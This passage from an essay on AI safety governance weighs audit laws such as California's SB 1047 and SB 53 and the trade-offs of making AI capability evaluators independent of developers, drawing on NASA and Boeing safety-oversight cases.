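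Laws could require a review instead of leaving the choice to the developer. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits by outsiders, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which the state enacted a year later, relies on disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. As enacted, the law does not require them to hire an auditor. Readers can therefore learn that a developer used few outsiders, but the developer can still choose to do the assessments itself.

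An audit requirement would still leave open who chooses and pays the auditor. A law that let each developer pick its own auditor could repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### The costs of separation

Evaluators need to know a model well to find out what it can do, and the people who know it best are those who helped build it. These people know which prompts tend to work, which test environments break and which odd results need checking. A separate department can lose some of this knowledge, and an outside organisation usually starts with less of it.

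This loss can outweigh the gain in honesty. The evaluator who believed 40% and reported 28% had full access to the model. Suppose an outsider has only a few days of capped access and honestly concludes that the chance is 25%. The biased report of 28% is still closer to the 40% that full access indicated. In capability testing, weak access and a pro-launch manager both make the model look safer, so a company cannot assume a more independent measurement will be more cautious. It would have to give the independent team at least the same model versions, tools and time as its own staff.

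Separating evaluators from product teams can also reduce their influence on a model's design. An evaluator who works with the training team can point out a problem while it is still easy to fix. A separate department may first see the model when it is nearly finished, when any objection could delay the launch. Boeing's unit members and engineers had similar difficulty discussing compliance early. A developer could reduce this problem by having one group advise the training team and another make the final measurement, but it would need enough skilled people for both.

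A department without power is also easy to ignore. Dulac and colleagues described four ways that a technical authority could fail. It could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that have too little effect on what engineers build and fly. An authority that blocks or delays too much can also lose its effect over time, because it loses the support it needs to be heard. An independent evaluator therefore has to be right about safe models as well as dangerous ones.

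Giving the department a veto would make it harder to ignore, but would also make a mistaken objection much more damaging. The choice of its head would matter more too, because a chief executive who cannot overrule the head of safety can still appoint someone agreeable. The Columbia board's proposal placed the funding and control of the new authority outside the shuttle programme, but both remained inside NASA, whose leaders had their own reasons for wanting the shuttle to fly. An AI developer's board would face the same limit, because it could protect evaluators from a product manager much more easily than from a commercial interest that the whole company shares.

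Outsiders escape that shared interest only if they can do without the developer's goodwill. An organisation that relies on developers' fees has a reason to keep them as clients, and one that takes no fees may still depend on them for access. Funding from foundations or governments would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but these funders may have their own views about how dangerous AI is. An evaluator who expects her funder to believe a model is dangerous could nudge her estimate upwards, as the one working for the pessimistic head of risk did.

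Developers also cannot outsource all of the work. In another simulation, Dulac and colleagues increased the share of shuttle work that NASA gave to contractors. Risk hardly changed at first, but rose steeply once the agency could no longer oversee the contractors and integrate their work. A developer that closed its own evaluation teams would have nobody to judge the quality of outside reports or notice dangerous results between outside reviews.
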